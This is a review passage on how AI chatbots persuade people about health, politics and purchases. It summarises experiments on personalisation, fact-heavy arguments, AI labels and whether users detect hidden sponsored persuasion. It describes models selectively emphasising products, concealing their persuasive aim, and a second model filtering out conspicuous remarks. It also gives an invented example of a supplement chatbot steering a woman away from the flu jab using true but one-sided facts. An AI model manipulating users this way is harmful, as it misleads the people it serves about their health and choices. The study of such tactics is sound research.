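The older research gives only hints about which kind of tailoring works best. *Tailored interventions to promote mammography screening* (2007) singled out programmes that used a physician's recommendation and the Health Belief Model, a theory about how people weigh the risk of a disease against the benefits and drawbacks of acting. A letter from such a programme might address a woman's own fear that the scan will hurt, which is close to reason-based tailoring. But Hao and colleagues found no strong evidence that any one strategy worked better than the others.

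It is also unclear whether it helps to keep updating the message, as a chatbot does with every reply. Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010), in *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change*, pooled 88 programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and mammography. Programmes that reassessed people and adjusted their messages became more effective over time than those that assessed them only once. A later meta-analysis of web programmes found no such advantage, according to *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, probably because most of the web programmes that updated their messages were for people with chronic conditions, who have to change more and keep it up for longer.

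### What a profile adds

The best result for group tailoring by AI comes from debates on American political and social questions, not health. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate topics such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

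GPT-4 with the six facts had 81% higher odds of moving participants towards its side than a human opponent without them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than the human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

Giving GPT-4 the facts multiplied the odds by about 1.5, the ratio of its two results (1.81 ÷ 1.22). The difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and only 150 people debated each version, so the true advantage could be much smaller. The debate format also makes the result hard to apply to patients, because a patient who asks about a drug has no side to defend. In every other condition, participants tended to become more convinced of the side they argued.

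Personal facts about its opponent did not noticeably change GPT-4's writing style, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised. If told that its opponent is unemployed, for example, a model might argue about the price of a school uniform instead of school discipline.

In another experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts had a language model tailor political messages to people's demographic attributes, and these were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the model had barely personalised the messages, and that the experiment should have used the rich psychological traits available instead of simple demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept the first point and agree that AI may yet make tailoring work. On the second, they answer that age, race and party strongly shape political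 views, and that real campaigns have this information but rarely have personality scores.

Matz's own experiments are the main evidence for personality tailoring by AI. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, mostly on advertisements. For example, they asked OpenAI models to write one iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", then checked whether people preferred the advert that matched their own personality. Of 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked fairly reliably for extraversion and openness to experience, but never for agreeableness.

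Only one of these tests concerned health. The researchers showed 192 people two messages encouraging exercise, one written for people who focus on achieving good outcomes and one for people who focus on preventing bad ones. Participants slightly preferred the message that matched their outlook, but the difference could be due to chance.

People may also rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded by it. Most of the sub-studies asked how persuasive people found an advert, and the results for how much people would pay were less consistent. A personalised advert for a weekend in Rome raised the amount people said they would pay by $117 compared with a generic advert, but a personalised advert for trainers had no clear effect. In a preregistered test where each person saw only one advert per topic, matching raised the ratings but not the amount people would pay. *The persuasive effects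 of political microtargeting*, which used real Facebook adverts, likewise measured how persuasive the adverts seemed.

### Facts in political conversations

The largest experiments on personalisation found that it added very little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three ways of personalising the conversations. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written explanation of it, trained models on conversations that included such information along with demographics, and used a second model with the same information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

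Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points out of 100 on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped much more. Conversations with that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that pay close attention to the listener did worse than the simple instruction, apparently because the model then had less to say. These were moral reframing, which links a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

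Hackenburg and colleagues also counted fact-checkable claims. Across the eight instructions they tested, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was high, at 0.76, but its uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few instructions to compare.

The extra facts were often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes that many claims probably runs out of accurate ones. A patient could not check 25 claims about a drug during a conversation, and might take the number of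 claims as a sign of expertise.

### Why the results conflict

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings on personalisation may conflict because experiments use it in different ways. Their designs differ most in what the untailored version could do.

| Study | What the tailoring used | Could the untailored version respond to the person? | What tailoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does tailoring matter?* | Questionnaire answers | No, it was printed | About 0.15 standard deviations of behaviour change |
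| Matz and colleagues, Rome advert | One personality trait | No, it was an advert | 0.43 points on a seven-point rating of persuasiveness |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Yes, in one or two sentences at a time | About 1.5 times the odds of greater agreement |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and, in some versions, demographics | Yes, at length | 0.43 points out of 100 |

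A printed letter contains nothing specific to its reader unless someone has tailored it, so a trial of tailored letters measures the whole benefit of fitting the message to the person. In the British experiments, people could tell the untailored chatbot their reasons during the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The personalised chatbot only received those reasons earlier. The 0.43 points therefore measure the small benefit of adding a profile to a conversation, not the whole benefit of answering people's reasons.

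In the same experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Some of this advantage may come from answering objections as they arise. But the conversations were also longer and had room for more facts, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

The debates run by Salvi and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because GPT-4 could respond to its opponent there too. The result may be partly luck. The short replies may also have mattered, since the researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three rounds. A model with so little space has to pick one argument, and a profile may help it pick well. A model with room for ten arguments will probably include one that suits almost anybody, even without a profile. If so, profiles matter more in a short advert or notification than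 in a long chat about a diagnosis. An experiment that varied both reply length and access to a profile could test this.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The clearest evidence on why AI conversations persuade comes from research on conspiracy beliefs. Earlier studies had found that talking to an AI could weaken these beliefs, but many features of the conversations might have explained the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

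Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, with an average just over 80. They then talked with GPT-4 in the first experiment or GPT-5.2 in the second, and rated the sentence again.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
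| 1 | Standard conversation, with evidence against the person's reasons | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI has instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
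| 2 | One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Two further versions of the first experiment changed only how the researchers measured belief, and they gave similar results to the standard conversation.

Removing evidence and reasoning cut the effect by about two thirds, and no other change clearly weakened it. Among people who initially leaned towards the theory, 16.5% leaned against it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% after the one without facts. However, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Warning people about the AI's aim, for example, could have reduced the effect by a quarter without the researchers detecting it.

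The AI without facts failed even though it built as much rapport as the standard version, judging by a language model's ratings of its opening messages. It still told people that it disagreed, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

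This approach does not address the person's reasons. Someone may believe that the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave where there is no wind. A story about the astronauts' families does not explain the flag, but the standard AI could point out that a rod along the top edge held it out. Participants' accounts fit this explanation. Those who changed their minds mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

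The number of facts seems to have mattered less here than in the political conversations. The brief version used about half as many words as the standard one and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. At the political rate of 0.3 points per claim, 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the brief version did slightly better than the standard one, and the statistical interval makes a loss of more than 1.5 points unlikely. A conspiracy theory may depend on two or three pieces of supposed evidence, so a few good answers can produce most of the effect. An opinion about taxes doesn't depend on a few claims in this way, so a long list of considerations may help more.

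Costello and colleagues did not test facts without tailoring. Every version with evidence aimed it at the person's own reasons, and the version without evidence could not rebut those reasons. The experiment therefore shows that the combination of facts and tailoring matters, but not how much each contributes. Measuring that would require another group of people who read a good general article debunking their theory.

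### What makes a tailored health argument dangerous

On this evidence, an AI's ability to give a ready and relevant answer to each objection is a greater danger in a health conversation than psychological profiling. But the evidence is indirect, because Salvi and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues studied politics, and *Just the Facts* studied conspiracy beliefs. Matz and colleagues mainly studied advertising, and their only health test was inconclusive.

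The best health evidence raises a doubt about the value of tailoring arguments to people's reasons. In the University of Pennsylvania trial on HPV vaccination, the chatbots knew each parent's main reason for hesitating, but an ordinary government leaflet did at least as well. Perhaps parents tend to share the same few worries about that vaccine, so a 600-word leaflet can answer most of them. People who believe conspiracy theories have a much wider range of reasons for their beliefs. Reasons also vary widely in many health decisions, which depend on a patient's own symptoms, other medicines or bad experience with a previous drug, and no leaflet covers all of these.

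In the invented example for the formula that compares harms, slanted answers caused the loss of 5,000 healthy years. If health choices responded in the same proportions as British political opinions, which nobody has shown, personalisation would add about 230 years to that loss. Packing the answers with facts, which made the political conversations 27% more persuasive, would add 1,350.

An operator can answer objections using only selected facts. Suppose the woman of 68 tells a chatbot run by a company that sells immune supplements that she is worried about the flu jab. It replies that many people feel unwell after the jab. When she says her doctor recommends it, the chatbot answers that older people's immune systems respond to the vaccine less strongly. When she says some protection must be better than none, it answers that in some winters the vaccine prevents fewer than half of cases. All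 three replies are true and relevant, but the chatbot never mentions that the vaccine makes her less likely to end up in hospital.

Each objection was a chance for her to reconsider, but the chatbot answered every one. The company didn't need her personality scores or browsing history, because she told the chatbot her doubts herself. Neither a ban on psychological profiling nor a rule that kept all personal information from the chatbot would have protected her, since she could still have typed her objections. The second rule would also stop an honest chatbot from checking whether a supplement is safe with her other medicines.

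## When people fail to notice that they are being persuaded

The 68-year-old woman who asked a supplement company's chatbot about the flu jab knew that she was typing to a machine, and nothing it told her was false. She could have known that every reply was true and still not have realised that the chatbot was steering her away from the vaccine. Detection includes recognising that a machine wrote a text, judging whether the text is true and noticing that it is meant to persuade, and people who manage one of these often fail at another. Baydili and colleagues similarly want online health content to be checked separately for its accuracy, how it was produced, its source and any intent to deceive. An intent to persuade is broader, because someone can push readers towards a choice without meaning to deceive them.

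### Whether a machine wrote it

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people tweets on subjects such as vaccines, masks, antibiotics and homeopathy for cancer. Twitter users had written half of the tweets, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written the other half. Half of the tweets from each source were false. Participants judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person or GPT-3 had written it.

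On authorship they were right half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. They recognised 63% of the human tweets but only 37% of GPT-3's, and this doesn't mean that they were good at spotting humans. Someone who never read the tweets and answered "human" 63% of the time would get the same scores:

0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.50

Newer tests have used longer health advice. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, gave 252 British adults three replies each to questions about diabetes or back pain. Participants judged whether each reply came from a doctor on Reddit or from GPT-3.5. Guessing would give 1.5 correct answers out of three on average. People averaged 2.02 on back pain and 1.42 on diabetes.

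Neither training nor experience of the illness made a measurable difference. The training used examples annotated to show habits of machine writing, such as repeating details from the question. Participants tended to take warmth and personal detail as signs of a human author. In their comments on the machine's replies, 29 people mentioned emotion in the diabetes advice and only one in the back pain advice, so GPT-3.5 may simply have written more warmly about diabetes. Because there were only three questions per illness, the gap between the illnesses could easily come from those particular replies.

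Professional knowledge doesn't seem to help much either. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a test in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice on mental health from an expert's. In another test, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts.

This failure matters for forum posts, reviews and articles, because readers have to guess who or what wrote them. People who open ChatGPT already know what they are talking to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had a chatbot argue for policies in conversations with 1,500 British adults, and 98% to 99% of them knew it was an AI, even in the group that saw no label. The chatbot still moved that group's opinions by 12.6 points out of 100. A notice about the chatbot's purpose made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade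 them, but a prominent AI label did not.

### Whether it is true

The people who could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those by humans were good at telling whether the same tweets were true. They correctly judged 92% of the false tweets by humans and 89% of the false ones by GPT-3. They did somewhat worse on true tweets, correctly judging 72% of those by humans and 84% of those by GPT-3. They also judged their own abilities fairly well. Before they saw their results, their confidence in spotting falsehoods rose from 3.05 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in spotting machine writing fell from about 2.7 to 1.7.

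The false tweets were probably easy to spot, though, because most people have already heard someone refute claims such as that the Earth is flat or that 5G is linked to COVID-19. A patient with a question about her own medicine has rarely heard the false answers refuted beforehand.

In a study from the MIT Media Lab, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Their paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, was published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then recruited three groups of about 100 people. Each person read ten answers from a pool of 90, which contained 30 by doctors and 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate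 ones by GPT-3.

People in the first group guessed who had written each answer and were right 50% to 53% of the time. Unlike the people who read tweets, they were confident in their guesses, at around 3.9 out of 5, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The second group judged whether each answer was valid without knowing its source. They accepted 95% of GPT-3's accurate answers, 87% of its inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between 87% and 81% could be due to chance. They were also about as willing to follow GPT-3's inaccurate advice as the doctors' advice.

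These figures don't show that 87% of people would believe a dangerous falsehood, because an answer could be classed as low-accuracy without any physician calling it wrong. When physicians were asked whether an answer was accurate, each "yes" earned it three points, each "maybe" two and each "no" one. A total of nine or less out of twelve counted as low-accuracy, so an answer with three maybes and a yes fell into that class. The physicians also appear to have known that they were rating a machine. Six other physicians, who rated answers by GPT-3 and by doctors without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy, so some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been no worse than the doctors'.

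The doctors' answers were also a weak standard. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors on such forums volunteer their answers and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. One of the published examples, on taping an athlete's fingers, is full of typing errors. Comparing GPT-3's accurate and inaccurate answers is therefore more informative than comparing its answers with the doctors'. Ordinary readers accepted the answers that physicians endorsed only 8 percentage points more often than the answers that physicians doubted. These readers were considering other people's problems, and might have read more carefully about their own.

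Fluency may explain part of this. Nan writes that people take fluent language as a sign of truth, and that models add technical terms, orderly reasoning and a confident tone. In the MIT study, people found GPT-3's answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'.

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) report a small Polish experiment that measured both authorship and credibility. Each of 99 students read one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. The students rated the accurate dialogue 5.3 out of 7 for credibility, a mildly pseudoscientific one 3.7, and one about muscles whose electromagnetic fields "realign neural pathways" 3.4.

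The students noticed that something was wrong but didn't clearly distinguish the mild version from the absurd one, though with 33 readers per dialogue, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The mild version is arguably more dangerous, because it claimed that exercise could completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression, and a depressed person could act on that. The 62% of students who realised that an AI was involved and those who thought they were reading two humans found the dialogues about equally credible.

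The answer that discouraged a different woman, the 58-year-old, from taking her statin contained no false sentences, so even a reader who caught every falsehood would find nothing wrong with it. To see the problem, the reader would have to notice which way the answer was pushing the woman.

### A bookshop with hidden favourites

The fullest test of whether people notice this kind of persuasion involved shopping, not health. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books. Each participant searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards.

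The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it displayed to be "sponsored". Because the choice was random, the sponsored books should have suited people as well as the rest, so shoppers who weren't influenced would pick one about 20% of the time. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
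|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | Showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Also argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion and label | Argued for them after a warning, with a "Sponsored" label on each | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | Argued for them while hiding the aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

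Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices. The researchers used five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them.

The persuasive chatbot praised the sponsored books, tied them to the reader's tastes and spent an average of 67 more words on each. It often added flattering claims that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue, but rarely invented facts that contradicted it. It also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly in a line or two. These two ways of playing down the alternatives had the strongest links with readers choosing a sponsored book, ahead of any form of praise. The models picked their own tactics in each conversation, so the links don't prove that the tactics caused the choices, but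 they suggest that selective emphasis can sell a product without much lying.

### What the detection score measures

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who had then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's score was the share of those picks that really were sponsored, or zero if the person had noticed nothing. The average is therefore roughly a product of two numbers:

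detection score = share who noticed any bias × share of their picks that were right

For the openly persuasive chatbot, this gives 0.223 × 0.801, or about 18%. The score is low because 78% of people noticed nothing. Those who did suspect the chatbot were usually right about what it was promoting.

In the two versions that only changed the order of the books, people's picks were right 24.4% and 37.6% of the time. Dividing the detection scores by these figures suggests that about 12% and 10% of people reported bias, so roughly one shopper in ten will apparently call a system biased when it has only put some books first. With concealed persuasion the figure was only slightly higher, at 14.6%, but those people's picks were right 68% of the time, so some of them had noticed real bias.

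Hiding the chatbot's aim to persuade roughly halved both its effect and the detection score. The openly persuasive chatbot raised sponsored choices 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance, and the concealed one raised them 21 points. Concealment probably weakened the effect because the most persuasive tactics are also the easiest to notice. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to be subtle, the models attached fewer caveats to the other books, described them almost as fully as the sponsored ones and appealed to the reader's tastes about half as often. Together with differences in wording, these changes statistically account for about nine tenths of the gap in sponsored choices.

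A company that wants its chatbot to sell as much as possible therefore has to accept that more customers will notice the persuasion. But the concealed version still did much better than the search page, and some companies would accept half the effect to avoid complaints. They could also automate the concealment. In the eight-week politics experiment, Velez and colleagues had a second model check whether each remark about basic income sounded natural or forced. If a forced remark came in the last paragraph of a reply, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

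Far more people, 61%, noticed in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4 steered shoppers towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. With only two products, an assistant that keeps returning to the same one is fairly conspicuous. Some of the 61% may also have been guessing, since people have good reason to say yes when asked whether a shopping assistant tried to influence them. Detection rates depend on the set-up, so neither 22% nor 61% is a general figure for how many people notice persuasion by AI.

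### What the "Sponsored" label did

People in the labelled version knew before they started that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted product had a "Sponsored" label. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the unlabelled version, and that difference could be due to chance.

The label may have weakened the persuasion a little, but it didn't come close to cancelling it. The reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so the two groups may have differed slightly from the start.

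The detection score of 35% is harder to interpret. It looks very low for information that was on the screen, but the question was about bias, and a shopper who had read an honest label might reasonably think the chatbot had been open with her. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed that a book was sponsored but didn't see the chatbot's arguments as part of the promotion. A label next to a title shows who paid, but not that the chatbot described the other four books in one dull line each.

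The researchers' best evidence for this comes from a second choice, in which participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, told people which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions. People who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as the others, so the explanation may have been new to them too. But the explanation also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, and that description alone could have led people to give up their books.

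Occasionally the model even turned the label into a selling point, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### From books to medicines

The 61% can't be assumed to hold for medicines. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. People who care that little about a choice are easy to sway. Someone choosing a blood thinner has far more reason to think carefully, and usually needs a doctor to prescribe it. Drugs, unlike novels, can also interact with each other, and a model with medical training data may refuse to promote one that is unsafe for the patient. In the supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, chatbots with a hidden goal did little better than a set of review cards, which also points to smaller effects in health.

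The result would apply best where the options are nearly equal and the patient decides alone, such as when choosing among five hay fever tablets in a pharmacy's app, five magnesium supplements or five clinics that offer the same scan. Advertising also seems to influence models most when the options are nearly equal. In the *Lancet Digital Health* experiment, an advertisement moved models from one acceptable drug to another but not to an unsuitable treatment.

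Persuasion could be harder to notice when the product is a medicine than when it is a book. A shopper may find it slightly odd to be warned about a novel and wonder why the assistant is so lukewarm. Patients expect warnings about medicines, and the warnings are usually true. A chatbot selling one hay fever tablet can mention that a rival makes some people drowsy and leave out that the tablet it is selling does too. The patient would probably take this as care, not salesmanship. No experiment has tested this, but it follows from what patients are used to reading. The hospital chatbot in Sichuan attached cautions to most of its mentions of medicines, and a patient could not have told from one conversation whether these reflected the evidence or a general slant.

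The participants in the book experiment also knew the product well. Frequent readers know what they like and can judge a recommendation by reading the book, but patients often don't know their own preferences and have no similar way to judge a recommendation.

### When detection is likely to fail

These experiments, together with the earlier ones on health, suggest six conditions that make persuasion hard to notice. Researchers have directly tested only one, building the influence into useful advice. The concealed chatbot helped people find a book while favouring some titles, and fewer people noticed than when it sold openly. Grok's remarks about South Africa were easy to spot because they didn't belong in the conversation, whereas a recommendation for a magnesium tablet fits naturally at the end of sound advice about sleep.

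The effect of *little prior knowledge* has been only partly tested, and it depends on the task. Knowledge appears to help people spot falsehoods. They caught about nine in ten false tweets on familiar myths but could barely tell good answers from doubtful ones when the medical questions were unfamiliar. These results come from two studies with different materials, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Experience of an illness made no difference to how well people judged authorship. Expertise may also do little to help people notice persuasive intent. Most of the physicians whom a rigged assistant led into harmful decisions in their own field reported nothing unusual about the assistant. But no one has compared experts and laypeople on the same slanted advice.

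The other four conditions are inferences. One is the lack of *a comparison text*. The researchers noticed that the cancer trial's consent form left out the risk of bleeding because they had two other versions of the form, while a patient would have had only one. Shulman and colleagues never showed participants two replies to the same question, so they didn't test whether a second reply would have helped. A simple experiment could give half the participants a slanted answer alone and the other half the same answer next to a neutral one.

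*True but selective content* contains no falsehoods for a fact-check to catch, but it is less certain whether it also hides the intent to persuade. Readers can notice an omission only if they already know what should be there. The problem is therefore worst for people who know least about the treatment, who are also the most likely to ask about it. We can't tell from the book experiment whether selective content hides the intent to persuade, because its chatbots combined selective emphasis with enthusiastic praise, which people can see.

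*Privacy* can also make persuasion harder to notice. Every patient who picks up a printed leaflet reads the same words, so one pharmacist who spots a missing side effect can complain on behalf of them all. A chatbot's answer may have only one reader, and the next patient gets different words. Two patients who compared their conversations would struggle to tell a slant from the ordinary variation between answers. The company can read all the conversations, but the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues suggests that users' ratings may be a poor guide to which ones are slanted.

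The last condition is a lack of *feedback on outcomes*. The 58-year-old who skipped her statin will probably not have a heart attack this year, with or without the drug, and she may then conclude that the chatbot was right. If she does have one, neither she nor her doctor can know whether the statin would have prevented it. Detecting the effect of such advice requires comparing large groups of patients, as Chen and colleagues did with thousands of hospital visits in Sichuan.

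## Why noticing is often not enough to resist

Suppose the 68-year-old woman who asked a supplement company's chatbot about the flu jab had realised halfway through that the company was using it to sell her something. She would still have read three true statements against the jab. The company's motive doesn't make any of them false, so she would be right to keep believing them. But she would be wrong to assume that, because the chatbot didn't mention hospital admissions, the vaccine doesn't prevent them. To avoid that mistake, she would have to ask herself what a supplement seller would leave out, and then look for it elsewhere.

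Someone who suspects that an AI is trying to talk her out of a vaccine can't tell from suspicion alone how much of what it says to discount. If she discounts too little, she still skips the vaccine, and if she discounts everything, she also ignores a true warning that it can cause a day or two of aches. This may be why warnings about a persuader's aim have done so little in experiments outside health. "Sponsored" labels hardly reduced how often people chose promoted books, and people who knew that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory changed their minds almost as much as people who didn't know.

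### Knowing that an AI is talking

A simpler warning is to tell readers only that a machine wrote the text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this warning on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message about one of four policies on which few people have firm views, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. An AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

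Readers' support for the policies moved by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they had registered it. But adding the AI label made no measurable difference, and the statistical interval rules out a change of more than about 2 points either way. Support moved about 1 point more with the human label than with the AI label, which could be chance. Older readers responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label called the AI an "expert", which may have reassured people, so a more sceptical label might have had a larger effect.

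In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o spent two rounds of conversation arguing against a belief that each of 955 participants had described. For 506 of them, the belief was a conspiracy theory, and for the other 449 it was something else that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to half the participants as an AI and to the other half as an "expert", without saying outright that the expert was human.

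Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. The "expert" disguise worked only partly. In their closing comments, 45% of that group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

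The label did matter in one experiment. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 people in the US and the UK who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. One group knew that it was an AI. The researchers told another group that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and made this plausible with delayed replies, occasional spelling mistakes and sessions only in office hours. A control group chatted with the AI about their experiences with the fire department.

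The researchers expected the AI label to help, because nobody loses face by giving in to a machine. But belief in their theory fell by only 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, compared with about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. It rose by just under 1 point in the control group. With the AI label, 12% of people ended up leaning against their theory, compared with 18% with the human label, but this difference could be due to chance.

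Part of the gap may come from whom Ballot and colleagues counted. They excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180, but they applied no such filter to the AI group. People who suspect the label is false may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall in belief in the human-label group would have been about 9 points, less than 2 points more than in the AI group. If they had reacted like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the gap would have been about 4 points. The excluded people started with similar levels of belief, but this doesn't show how they responded.

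Still, health may be different. Baydili and colleagues describe studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people look harder at the source when the subject affects them personally, and that the public has become warier of chatbots. Their participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounts for much of the gap. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have called the AI biased because it had just contradicted them.

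In all three experiments, people who knew they were dealing with an AI still changed their minds. The results on labels conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Gallegos and colleagues included readers who saw no label, so their result estimates the effect of a labelling rule. Ballot and colleagues compared disclosing the AI with presenting it as human, so their result estimates what a persuader could gain by posing as a person. The 7-point figure from the COVID-19 experiment is the relevant one for someone who opens ChatGPT knowing it is an AI.

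These results do not yet show a failure to resist, because the AI relied on facts and evidence in all three experiments. A reader who finds a sound argument convincing has no reason to reject it after learning that an AI wrote it. If the AI label did weaken the effect of the COVID-19 conversations, it made a needed correction less effective. No participant saw an AI label on a misleading argument about their health.

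### A friendly tone and a chance to check

The experiment with the false health assistant in Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* comes closer, because all the information at issue was wrong. Participants picked a question from a list and believed they were testing an AI, but they still trusted the chattier version more.

Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or sense emotion. This assumption usually makes people a little wary. A conversational style keeps it from coming to mind, so people don't apply their usual doubts even though they know they are talking to a machine. Because they already know this, an "AI" label can't restore those doubts.

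The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. One version offered no check, and another showed only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The other two had a button that let people see whether evidence backed the answer. In one of these, people had to click the button before they could continue, and in the other it was optional.

The icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button trusted the assistant less, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. According to McVerry, nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice, which is a high rate for a question they had picked from a list. Still, more than half left a false health claim unchecked.

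People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button is a better test because everyone who got it had to click. But the check worked because the answers were false. The one-sided answer about statins would have passed the check, and the woman might then have trusted it more.

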